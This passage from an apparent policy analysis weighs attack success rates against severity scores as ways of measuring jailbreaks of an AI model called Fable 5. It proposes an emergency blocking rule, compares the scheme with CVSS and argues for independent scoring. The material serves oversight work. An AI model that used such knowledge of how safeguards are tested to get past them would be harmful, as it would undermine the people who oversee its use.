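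| Separate bypasses achieve 36 goals, but the answers resemble public tutorials | 12% | None |
| One public prompt achieves 240 goals with expert-level answers | 80% | Critical |

A 5% limit on the ASR would catch the third model and miss the second. A limit on severity scores would do the reverse, which is better if the aim is to prevent serious attacks. But a severity score describes one known jailbreak. It doesn't show how many others exist, and a model may have no bad scores only because nobody has tested it.

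Counting jailbreaks can also rank models differently from weighing them by severity. If each CJS level were five times as serious as the one below, one CJS-3 jailbreak would be as serious as 25 at CJS-1, so a model with one CJS-3 jailbreak would be worse than a model with 20 at CJS-1. The factor of five is made up for this example. Anthropic says only that each level is "several times" worse, so a regulator couldn't yet do this calculation precisely.

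Severity scores partly reflect how often a jailbreak works. In its June outline, Anthropic gave a higher score for ease of weaponisation to a jailbreak that works on the first or second try than to one that needs many retries. Testers could make this part of the score less subjective by reporting the success rate per attempt on a fixed set of goals.

### Using severity and frequency together

One way to combine the measures is to count only successes with a capability gain above zero. Suppose attackers achieve 24 of 300 cyber goals, for an ASR of 8%, and reviewers find that 15 of the 24 successful answers offer nothing beyond public tools. The adjusted rate is 9 of 300, or 3%, so the model stays under a 5% limit. This applies the idea behind the two-part trigger to each answer instead of to the model. But the adjusted rate can fall even if the safeguards don't improve. If public tools can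 match six of the remaining nine answers within a year, the rate drops to 1%.

The other way is to give the two measures different jobs. A severity score suits the reports that arrive between official tests, when a regulator has to decide quickly whether to restrict access. An ASR suits the scheduled test, where the question is how well the safeguards hold up in general. The example rule could therefore add an emergency provision:

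> If an independent panel rates a reported jailbreak high or critical, the developer must block the affected use of the model within 24 hours. The block ends when the developer's fix withstands new variations of the jailbreak. The regulator must also order a new test of the model's attack success rate in the affected field.

A severe jailbreak would thus restrict access immediately, but it would delay training only if the new test also showed a high ASR and the developer failed to fix the problem within the 90-day repair period. Blocking only the affected use would have been much narrower than the June order, under which people lost access to Fable 5 even for tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The panel would need separate scales for chemical and biological misuse because the two existing ones cover only cybersecurity.

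Software security shows the risk of relying on severity alone. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which inspired Anthropic's scale, rates software flaws from 0 to 10. US agencies used these scores for years to set repair deadlines, but Resilient Cyber reports that CISA has replaced that approach with one that uses a wider set of factors. The scores did not reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether attackers could reach the affected system. A separate system now estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days. Jailbreak scores have a similar gap, because the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. The panel should therefore also consider what the jailbroken model is connected to.

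Resilient Cyber argues that the companies under assessment shouldn't own the scale, and prefers an independent security organisation such as OWASP, which is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author helped to found that project, so he isn't neutral about who should run the scale, but the conflict of interest he describes is real. Nearly all of the argument over Fable 5 was about the capability gain, and a developer that scored its own jailbreaks could end the process by scoring that gain as zero. An independent panel should therefore assign the capability score and publish its comparison with weaker models, without details that would help an attacker. It should also score discoverability as if the technique were already public, because a developer can't guarantee that it will stay secret until a fix is ready.
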